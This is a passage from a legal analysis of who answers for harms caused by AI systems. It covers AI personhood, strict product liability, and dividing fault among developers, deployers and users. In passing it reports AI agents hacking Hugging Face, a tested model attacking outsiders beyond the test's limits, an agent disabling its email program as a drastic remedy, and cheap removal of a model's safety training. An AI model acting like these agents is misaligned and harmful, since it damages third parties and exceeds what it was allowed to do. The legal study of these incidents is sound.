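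The best argument for holding an AI system itself responsible is that victims would have someone to sue. If the household robot were a legal person with $500,000 of insurance, the infant's parents could sue it even if its makers had been careful. They would still need a standard for judging the robot's conduct. The commission asked whether a court should compare an AI system with a reasonable human professional, when the system may be better than a human at some parts of the job and worse at others.

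Legal personality could also leave victims worse off, because a company could use the AI system as what the commission calls a "liability shield". Suppose the pharmacy chain makes its chatbot a separate legal person and gives it $250,000. The chatbot's advice injures three children, at a cost of $200,000 each. If the families can sue only the chatbot, they can recover at most $250,000 of the $600,000 they are owed. Under present law, the chain would owe the full amount if it had been negligent. Lawmakers could require a larger fund, but if they can make the chain pay into a fund, they can make it buy insurance in its own name without making the chatbot a legal person.

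That reply fails if nobody can find the owner. Krook describes agents whose users are anonymous, and such an agent might hold its own cryptocurrency. A claim against the agent's assets could then be the only one worth bringing. Shipping law has long allowed something similar. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim even if the owner never appears, and nobody has to believe that the ship did wrong.

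An AI agent is also harder to identify than a ship. OpenAI's agents ran on a small number of models, and many of their runs had ended by July 12, more than a week before OpenAI traced the attack to them. If each run is a separate person, most of the culprits had disappeared before anyone could identify them. If the model is the person, deleting it would punish the agent that refused along with those that attacked. The Law Commission noted that AI persons would need identifiers, as people have names and birth dates, but creating a register would first require deciding what counts as one system.

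### What legislators have decided

Legislators have mostly moved away from the idea of holding AI systems themselves responsible. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and by 2020 the Parliament had dropped the proposal.

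Three American states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI systems, as well as to animals and parts of the natural environment: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property and make their owners or users responsible for the harm the systems cause. Denying personhood prevents the system itself from being held liable, but it doesn't establish who is liable instead unless the statute says so, as Ohio's bill does.

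It may also be possible to get around laws that ban AI personhood by using a limited liability company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2015 that American business law already lets someone set up such a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave it with no human members. If he is right, the company would be the legal person and the AI system would only run it. Other lawyers dispute his argument.

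California took a different approach with Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 1, 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This denies both developers and deployers the defense that the tribunal took Air Canada to be making. It might help California's attorney general in his suit against OpenAI, although he is suing on the public's behalf and the statute refers to harm to the plaintiff.

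The statute leaves other defenses intact, including that the defendant did not cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was more at fault. If the father sued in California, the pharmacy chain could not argue that its chatbot had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have predicted the chatbot's answer. The father would also have to prove that someone had been careless.

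## Liability without fault: product liability and dangerous activities

Under strict liability, the father would not have to prove that anyone was careless. Its supporters think the law should compensate victims and make whoever can best reduce harm pay for it. Neither aim requires proof that a manager knew about the wrong dose, and the girl's hospital bills are the same either way.

### An exploding bottle

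The best-known version of this argument comes from Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co. (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting bottles of Coca-Cola into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand and cut it badly. She could not say what the bottler had done wrong, but the California Supreme Court upheld her award because the jury could infer negligence from the explosion itself. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but called this route "needlessly circuitous". He thought that if a careful bottler was going to lose regardless, the court should openly hold it liable without negligence.

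Traynor's reasons were practical. A manufacturer can anticipate hazards that its customers cannot. An injury may ruin the person who suffers it, while the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost through its prices. Victims also rarely know enough about a factory to prove what went wrong there. This problem is worse with trained models, because even their makers may not know what went wrong. No other judge joined Traynor's opinion, but the court adopted his rule in 1963 and most American states followed.

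Strict liability also affects whether a company offers a product at all. Suppose the pharmacy chain takes every reasonable precaution, and its chatbot earns $300,000 a year but still causes $500,000 of injuries. Under negligence law the chain owes nothing and keeps the chatbot. Under strict liability it would lose $200,000 a year, so it would withdraw the chatbot or find a safer one. Withdrawing it could be a mistake if the chatbot also prevents injuries, because the chain must compensate the children the chatbot harms, with no deduction for the injuries it prevents in others.

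### The EU's revised directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this approach to AI, replacing product liability rules from 1985. It covers products that companies first place on the market or put into service from December 9, 2026, a day earlier than the original text said. Each member state must write it into national law, but less than four months before that date, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

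Software counts as a product under the directive, whether it runs on the customer's device or the supplier's servers. The recitals, which explain the articles, include AI systems in this category and treat their developers as manufacturers. The directive does not cover free, open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

Information is not a product either. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The pharmacy chain could argue that its chatbot's advice is also information rather than a product. The father's best reply is that the chatbot is software designed to compose advice, so a wrong dose is a malfunction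 of the product. I don't expect courts in every member state to agree on this at first.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Warnings cannot make a defective product safe, so a notice that the chatbot sometimes makes mistakes would not be enough to protect the chain.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose that defense if the defect came from software within their control, including a model that keeps learning. They keep control for as long as they can supply updates. If learning or an update changes a system substantially, the directive treats it as a new product from that date. Under the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The maker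 of Matthias's learning elevator would therefore be liable for what the elevator learned to do, but the stranded executive would still get no compensation because he lost only money.

### Proving a defect

Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, if necessary in a form that is easy to understand. The court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. If the company does not disclose the evidence as ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use, as in Escola.

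Another presumption applies when a case is too technically complex to prove in the usual way. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

It also has a defense that brings back part of the argument about foreseeability. A company is not liable if even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The household robot's makers could try this defense, but as in negligence, the result may depend on how broadly the court describes the problem. Member states can limit or remove it, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

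### Who pays, and for what

The victim can sue the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of any defective component. A company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer counts as one. The father could therefore sue the AI company that supplied the model, and also the pharmacy chain if it had branded the chatbot as its own. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, its importer or authorized representative there is also liable.

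The directive is much less generous about which losses count.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognized psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to property | Yes, except the defective product itself and property used only for work |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the victim uses the data for work, even partly |
| Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination | No |
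| A company's own losses | No |

These limits matter for AI agents that handle money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive stops companies from avoiding liability by contract, but only for the losses it covers.

A second EU law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with the other losses. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of information about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what its system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

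The summer's break-ins restarted the argument. In October 2026 Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, called for a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, from the center-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. But that act works mainly through duties and fines and gives victims no right to damages. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, said that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when big companies run harmful experiments. Reviving the 2022 text would only partly fix this, because victims would still have to prove fault.

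### Are chatbots products in America?

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide following long conversations with its companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed, treating the app as a product where they concerned its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) presents the question of whether the app is a product as decided, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes it as still open. The parties settled before any court reached the merits.

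That distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the same training shapes both how it behaves and what it says. The distinction may be tested in Raine v. OpenAI, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI denies liability and has argued that Adam misused the product.

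In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* shows that families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco on December 1.

Other plaintiffs never used the chatbot. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that ChatGPT was defective because it did not challenge the shooter. They also accuse OpenAI of negligence for not alerting the authorities. OpenAI disputes claims about its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026). American law often lets bystanders sue over defective products, but a third party's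 deliberate crime makes causation much harder to prove.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

Product liability normally requires a product that somebody has supplied, but an older doctrine makes people strictly liable for harm caused by certain dangerous activities. In Rylands v Fletcher (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbor's coal mine, and the House of Lords held the owner liable although he had not personally been careless. American courts apply a similar rule to blasting with explosives. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

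Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that training and deploying advanced AI should fall into this category. He was mainly concerned with disasters too large for the developer to pay for. He proposed that when a smaller accident reveals the risk of such a disaster, courts should charge the developer for that risk through punitive damages, which are added to compensation.

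Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but a developer that would go bankrupt long before paying $1 trillion has little reason to take that full amount into account. Suppose the model also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $1 million accident that exposes the same danger. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would be $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the $1 trillion outcome.

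The arithmetic is sound, but a court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for serious wrongdoing, which Weil would not require. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, but here they would be 1,000 times as much.

### The four incidents

OpenAI's breach largely falls outside the EU directive, even leaving aside its date. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never placed on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A company that develops a product for its own use still counts as a manufacturer, and it can be liable once it puts the product into service. But that means first using it commercially in the EU, and a court might not count an internal test as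 commercial use even if it took place there. Hugging Face's losses are a more certain obstacle, and would have ruled out a claim even if OpenAI had put the model on sale first. Hugging Face is a company, and the agents copied its business data, which the directive would not cover even if they had destroyed it.

Weil's approach avoids the first problem because it applies to development as well as sale. Letting hundreds of agents practice hacking with their safety filters off is not a common activity. But stolen code is not obviously physical harm. And the more OpenAI's mistakes suggest that better containment would have stopped the agents, the stronger the case for negligence and the weaker the case that the activity is dangerous even with reasonable care.

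Neither rule would lead to damages in the Mythos 5 test, because AISI found no real-world harm. Even Weil's punitive damages require a victim with a successful claim, so nobody would owe damages for a near miss.

The Cruise case fits product liability best. Under the EU rules, Cruise could count as a manufacturer without selling its taxis, and it would have put them into service by carrying passengers. A car that drives off with a woman underneath it is plainly less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Another driver hit her first, but that would not reduce Cruise's liability for injuries its taxi helped cause. Product liability does not cover Cruise's false report to regulators, which was wrong because people at Cruise left out what they knew.

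Moffatt, the only victim in the four incidents who won a ruling, would have had no claim under strict product liability, because his loss was purely financial. The directive does not cover such losses, and American product liability law generally excludes them.

### Paying without blame

Traynor wanted manufacturers to spread the cost of injuries "among the public as a cost of doing business". Critics object that a company may then decide that some injuries are worth paying for. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centers that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents now felt they were paying for a service.

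The fine was small, and a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have more reason to stop. But deterrence doesn't fully answer the objection. If the pharmacy chain knows that its chatbot is injuring children and keeps using it because the profits exceed the compensation, it wrongs those children even if it compensates their families.

Supporters reply that strict liability can stand beside punishment for fault. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co. (1981), a California appeals court upheld both against Ford after a Pinto was hit from behind and caught fire, killing the driver and badly burning a 13-year-old boy. The victims could win compensation for the defective design without proving what Ford knew. After hearing evidence that Ford's managers knew the fuel system was unsafe and decided against cheap improvements, the jury added $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial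 judge cut to $3.5 million.

This combination lets victims recover damages without waiting for proof of guilt, but less evidence of what a company knew may come out. Victims who can win without that evidence have less reason to look for it, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence is disclosed. Regulators and prosecutors would then have to find it themselves.

Several US senators want makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Civil liability could apply without a guilty mind, but criminal liability would still require a rule about whose mental state counts as the company's, unless Congress also created crimes that require no mental state.

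## Dividing liability between developer, deployer and user

If the father wins his case over the fever syrup, the court may hold both the AI company and the pharmacy chain liable. The theories of fault can establish each company's liability, but not its share of the damages. One wrong dose can result from a combination of poor training, a launch with no pharmacist checking the answers, and a parent's badly worded question.

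### Five criteria and one hiring tool

Arguments about who should bear a loss repeatedly use five criteria: control over the cause, knowledge of the risk, benefit from the activity, ability to prevent the harm, and ability to pay for or insure against it. These criteria often, but not always, point to the same party.

Suppose a large software company sells a tool that scores job applicants, and a trucking firm with 60 employees uses it to choose whom to interview. The tool marks applicants down for employment gaps, so it rejects many women who took time off to raise children. The developer's tests had shown this. The developer mentions in the manual that clients can switch off the penalty for gaps, but the trucking firm left it on.

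| Criterion | Who should bear more | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the cause | Trucking firm, narrowly | The developer chose the default, but the firm could have changed it |
| Knowledge of the risk | Developer | Its tests had shown the effect; the firm had only a line in a manual |
| Benefit | Trucking firm | It saves $40,000 a year in recruiters' time and pays $5,000 for the tool |
| Ability to prevent | Developer | Changing the default costs it $50,000; checks by all 2,000 clients would cost $1,000 each, or $2 million |
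| Ability to pay or insure | Developer | It is far larger |

The law professor Guido Calabresi made the classic argument for the fourth criterion in 1970. If the law makes whoever can prevent an accident most cheaply pay for it, that party has a reason to prevent it, and society spends less on accidents and precautions combined. But that party is not always the most blameworthy. If the firm's recruiter had noticed that almost no mothers reached the interview stage and had kept quiet, the firm would deserve a larger share of the liability, even though the developer could still have fixed the problem more cheaply.

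Ability to pay is a poor guide to fault, since it would make the richest company answer for everyone else's carelessness. Courts mostly ignore it when dividing liability, unless a party cannot pay its share. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, American juries should consider what each party did, what it knew or intended, and how strongly its conduct contributed to the harm. English judges divide damages as is "just and equitable", given each party's responsibility. Evidence of what a defendant can afford is generally irrelevant to fault and compensation, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*.

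### From percentages to dollars

Suppose a warehouse company runs an AI-controlled forklift, and a self-employed operator gives it instructions. The forklift hits a visiting electrician who had stepped over a marked safety line, causing him $1,000,000 in losses. A jury puts 30% of the fault on the developer, 50% on the warehouse company as deployer, 10% on the operator as user and 10% on the electrician. Most American states deduct the victim's share, so the electrician can claim $900,000. If all three can pay, he gets $300,000 from the developer, $500,000 from the warehouse company and $100,000 from the operator.

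Now suppose the warehouse company is bankrupt and uninsured. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the electrician recovers $400,000. Under joint and several liability, he can demand the full $900,000 from any defendant at fault, and he would presumably choose the developer. The developer can then ask the others to contribute, but its claim against the warehouse company is worthless.

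Some states divide the missing share among everyone else, including the victim, in proportion to fault. The warehouse company's $500,000 would then be split among the developer, the operator and the electrician in the ratio 3:1:1, and the electrician would recover $800,000.

| Rule, with the deployer bankrupt | Electrician recovers | Most he can collect from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $400,000 | $300,000 |
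| Joint and several liability | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Missing share spread over the rest | $800,000 | $600,000 |
| Joint and several only at 51% fault or more | $400,000 | $300,000 |

The last row is a common compromise. Nobody in the warehouse case reaches 51%, so the electrician again recovers $400,000. Raising the warehouse company's share to 51% would not help him, because it would then owe everything but have no money. The threshold helps only when the party most at fault can also pay. If the jury had put the developer at 50% and the warehouse company at 30%, the electrician would recover $600,000. At 51% and 29% he would recover $900,000, so $300,000 would depend on a single percentage point, which no jury can really measure.

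Nguyen and colleagues call such jumps "cliffs", and the victim's own fault can create one too. In states with a 50% bar, an electrician who was 49% at fault could claim $510,000, but one who was 50% at fault could claim nothing. A few states still refuse all compensation to victims who were even slightly at fault, so this electrician, who was 10% at fault, would lose the entire $900,000.

The argument for joint and several liability is that somebody has to bear the risk of a bankrupt defendant, and the developer, unlike the electrician, chose to do business with the warehouse company and could have insisted that it carry insurance. The argument against is that a party barely at fault can end up paying for nearly everything. In Walt Disney World v. Wood (1987), a man rammed his fiancée's car on a miniature racetrack at Disney. The jury found him 85% at fault, her 14% and Disney 1%, and Disney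 had to pay 86% of her damages.

That worry applies to AI developers, since thousands of small companies may use one model and the developer would have to cover any damages they couldn't pay. But a developer that sells access can screen its customers and charge riskier ones more, which a theme park can hardly do with its visitors. Florida ended joint and several liability in 2006, and its current rule shaped the best-known American verdict on a partly automated product.

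### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

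In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault for a crash on the driver, McGee, and 33% on Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and done more to keep drivers attentive, and that the name "Autopilot" misled people. McGee had the most direct control over the car, but Tesla was better placed to foresee that drivers would stop paying attention and could have redesigned the system for all of them at once.

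Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, with no reduction for McGee's fault. Tesla, which bore a third of the fault, therefore owes about $243 million, nearly twice the victims' total losses.

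Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Four business groups backed Tesla in July in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that McGee had his foot on the accelerator and "overrode every safety feature", and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also argue that the features Tesla left out were not standard in the industry, and that one of them, automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane, might have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there.

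This argument is that Tesla should bear no liability, rather than a share smaller than 33%. The point about the accelerator is the strongest, because it concerns whether a different design would have changed the outcome. The point about industry standards is weaker because a whole industry can be careless, as the 1932 ruling against the owner of the tugs without radios showed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share, which would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

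The outcome depended heavily on who was hurt. Marquette University Law School notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver, and that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing. Tesla could therefore owe $43 million in compensation or nothing for the same design. Users of other AI systems face the same problem. A man who carelessly follows a chatbot's advice on wiring his house may get nothing for his own burns, while the neighbor whose house also burns down can recover from the chatbot's developer.

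It also depended on evidence that Tesla held. Electrek reports that Bloom sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations, after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist. AI developers usually hold the logs too, and a jury that never sees them will probably assign more fault to the person whose mistake is visible.

### Colorado's law on relative fault

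Colorado has a statute that divides liability between developers and deployers. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about people's access to jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and some other services. The governor signed it on May 14, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026), but the January date still stood on November 20 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

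If a rejected applicant sues under Colorado's anti-discrimination law, the court must divide liability between developer and deployer according to their "relative fault". The statute lists no factors for measuring relative fault, so lawyers can still argue about all five criteria. But it makes a developer liable only to the extent that the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

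The trucking firm used the hiring tool as the developer intended, so the developer would share the liability. If the firm had used the scores to choose which drivers to lay off, and the developer had never offered the tool for that, the firm alone would be liable. This gives developers a reason to describe their products' uses as narrowly as they can. But marketing counts as well as the manual, so if a salesman suggests using the scores for layoffs, the developer may be liable for that use too.

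The law also affects whether each side can claim ignorance. Developers must give deployers a statement of the software's known limitations and harmful uses, with instructions for monitoring it. A trucking firm that received a clear warning about career gaps could hardly say it didn't know about the problem, and a developer that withheld its test results would weaken its own defense.

These rules on fault apply only to discrimination claims. The law also generally excludes chatbots that just answer questions, if nobody intends them for decisions of this kind and their terms of use forbid using them that way. The law would not help the father in the pharmacy case.

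### Article 25 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties before any harm happens. For a "high-risk" system, such as a hiring tool, most duties fall on the provider, which is roughly the developer. Under Article 25, another company takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

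If the trucking firm retrained the hiring tool on records of its own past hires, it could well become the provider. It would have to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of the training data, keep technical documentation and build in human oversight, which is a lot of work for a firm of 60 people. The original developer would no longer count as the provider of that version, but it would still have to cooperate and hand over the necessary information unless it had clearly said that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

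A regulator can apply this rule without deciding who was at fault, because all the provider's duties move from one company to another. But the transfer may have little to do with what caused the harm. If the original tool already marked applicants down for career gaps and the retrained one still does, the retraining did not cause the discrimination. Article 25 does not determine who owes damages, so a court could still hold the original developer liable for the original flaw.

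Colorado's definition is narrower. A company that modifies such software becomes a developer only if it deliberately and materially changes the software's intended use, so retraining it for the same job would not be enough. A company that makes such a change can take the earlier developer's place.

### Contracts that move the loss

Developers and deployers can also agree between themselves who will pay. AI companies' standard terms commonly cap what a customer can claim from them, often at about a year's fees. Many also require the customer to indemnify the AI company, which means covering its losses from claims that arise from the customer's own product.

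An indemnity can decide which company finally pays for an injury, but it does not bind the victim. In the 1946 case about the crane driver, the hire contract described the driver as the cargo firm's employee, and the House of Lords still held the harbor authority liable to the injured man. In Thompson v T Lohan (1987), a company hired out an excavator with a driver, whose carelessness killed a man. The dead man's widow recovered damages from the driver's employer, which then passed the loss to the hirer under the terms of hire.

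Suppose the warehouse company had promised to indemnify the forklift's developer. If both are solvent, the electrician collects $300,000 from the developer, which recovers it from the warehouse company. The warehouse company then bears $800,000 in total, although it was 50% at fault. If the warehouse company is bankrupt, the developer recovers nothing and bears whatever the apportionment rules assign it. Indemnities from thousands of small customers may therefore fail a developer in the biggest cases, which are the most likely to bankrupt a small customer.

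Nguyen and colleagues leave the split of liability between developer and deployer to contract law, because both are probably corporations and well placed to negotiate. That seems right for their example, in which Microsoft built a Bing chatbot on OpenAI's model. The argument seems weaker when a trucking firm clicks "accept" on a software company's terms without negotiating them.

In the discrimination cases it covers, Colorado's new law voids any clause between developer and deployer that shifts liability for a party's own acts, though both may still buy insurance. The law makes an exception for a developer that gave the required information and whose customer used the software for something it was never offered for. The argument for voiding these clauses is that a developer able to pass on every loss has little reason to change a bad default. The argument against is that a deployer may accept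 more risk for a lower price, and is sometimes the party best able to check the results. With the hiring tool, the first argument is better because the developer could fix the problem for a fortieth of what its clients would spend on checking.

### Models that anyone can alter

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model, alter it and run it on their own computers. These developers cannot monitor, update or recall the copies. They usually have no contract with the deployer beyond the license, and they may earn nothing from the use that causes the harm.

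Control and benefit are therefore reasons to put the larger share of liability on whoever altered the model. A person who deliberately removes its safeguards is also more blameworthy than a developer that put them there. Mukherjee and Chang expect developers to borrow an argument from Sony v. Universal (1984). In that case, the US Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for customers' copyright infringement because the recorder had substantial lawful uses.

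The case against the developer depends on what it knew when it released the model. In 2023 researchers at Palisade Research removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. A developer that publishes weights today should expect somebody to do the same. It can test a version without the safety training before release, and it can't undo the release afterward. The source of the dangerous ability would also be important to a jury. If the alteration taught the model something new, most of the fault belongs to the person who altered it. If the original model could already do the damage and the alteration only stopped it from refusing, the release contributed much more to the harm.

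The EU's approach is poorly suited to cheap alterations of AI models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models suggest that a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Reaching that threshold for a large model would cost millions of dollars, but a $200 alteration can remove the safeguards.

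Victims may never find the person who altered the model. If a jury assigns 80% of a $1,000,000 loss to that unknown person and 20% to the developer, an innocent victim recovers $200,000 from the developer under several liability and the full $1,000,000 under joint and several liability. Where juries may assign fault to people who are not in court, as the Miami jury did with McGee, the developer has good reason to blame the missing person. The developer could not have screened that person, which weakens the case for making it pay the whole sum, but it gave up the power to screen anyone when it published the weights.

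### Anthropic's share and AISI's

The Mythos 5 test is the only one of the four incidents with a known developer and a separate deployer. Anthropic built the model, and AISI wrote the instructions and set the conditions. Nobody suffered a loss, but suppose the maintainer had accepted the malicious code and it had done £1,000,000 of damage to other people's computers. If both were at fault, an English court could order either one to pay the full amount and then divide the cost between them. Both can presumably pay, so the split would matter far more to them than to the victims.

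Separating a model's effects from those of its setting is difficult even in a small experiment. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note that a provider shapes an AI agent through training, and its owner through instructions, tools and permissions. One agent in their study had to keep an email secret but had no tool for deleting it, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the secret was gone. The owner was responsible for the missing tool, but the choice of such a drastic remedy probably owed more to training.

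AISI's later simulations show why causation alone cannot divide the fault. An explicit instruction not to attack usually stopped Mythos 5, and its successor hardly ever attacked, though perhaps partly because it suspected a test. Either better instructions or a better model would probably have prevented most of the attacks on its own, so the two effects add up to more than 100%. Shares of fault must total 100%, so a court would need to look at what each organization knew and what it could easily have done to prevent the attacks.

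The best case for putting the larger share of liability on Anthropic begins with Mythos 5, which took part in about a third of the runs but carried out nearly all the actions beyond the test's limits. Anthropic had seen the relevant tendencies and knew far more than any tester could about how it had trained the model, including the faulty tasks. Changing the model also protects everyone who uses it, whereas AISI could protect only the people its own test might reach. AISI was also doing what society wants an independent tester to do by discovering dangerous behavior before the public encounters it.

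The case against AISI is that somebody who tests for dangerous behavior has to plan for finding it. AISI had Anthropic's published warnings, but it left internet access on, did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone and had nobody watching. Only AISI could have changed all three that week, and adding a few sentences of instructions would have taken almost no effort. Most of the other models in its later replays often attacked too, so a different developer's model might well have caused trouble in the same setting.

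On the known facts, AISI's share looks somewhat larger, because it could most easily have taken precautions and had direct control during the test. Evidence about what the two organizations told each other could change that. If Anthropic had unpublished results showing that Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, and handed the model over without mentioning them, most of the fault would be Anthropic's. The same would be true if AISI had asked whether open internet access was safe with this model and Anthropic had said yes. If Anthropic had asked for a closed network and AISI had refused, nearly all the fault would be AISI's. A contract between them could change which of them finally paid, but not what the owners of the damaged computers could claim.

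## Whom people blame when an AI system takes part in a harm

Ordinary habits of blame affect how each theory of responsibility works in practice. A judge who divided the fault between Anthropic and AISI would have to give reasons, but an American jury usually assigns percentages without explaining them. Prosecutors choose whom to charge, and legislators write liability rules with voters in mind. If jurors tend to blame whoever typed the instruction, a rule that looks strict on developers may cost them little in damages.

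### Taking the AI system off the verdict form

Verdict forms list people and companies but not AI systems, so nobody can tell from a real verdict whether jurors blamed the system and had to assign that blame elsewhere. To find out, Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in an online experiment reported in November 2026. They first taught the participants that legal fault means carelessness that caused a foreseeable harm.

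Each participant judged two of four stories. In every story, a victim lost $100,000 and sued both the person who used an AI system and the company that built and deployed it.

- A fan cloned an influencer's voice, and a scammer played a recording to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan, ignored its warning to see a doctor, and fasted on a friend's advice.
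- An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which memorized it and gave excerpts to strangers, so the publisher canceled the book deal.
- An AI system deleted a shop's records while fixing a restaurant's website on the server they shared.

In the first phase, participants divided the fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told participants that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, participants learned how the law converts percentages of fault into money and could revise their answers using an on-screen calculator.

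In the first phase, 36% of participants assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one story. They did so in nearly 40% of answers about the novel and 37% about the deleted records, but only 16% about the kidnapping and 10% about the diet. Their answers depended little on how humanlike they considered the AI systems they used themselves.

Three participants first gave the same answers about the novel: 10% for the author, 40% for the company, 35% for the editor and 15% for the AI system. Each then dealt with the system's 15% differently. The last two columns show what the author would recover if the editor had no money.

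| Participant | Author | Company | Editor | Recovery if the company pays only its share | Recovery under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Second | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
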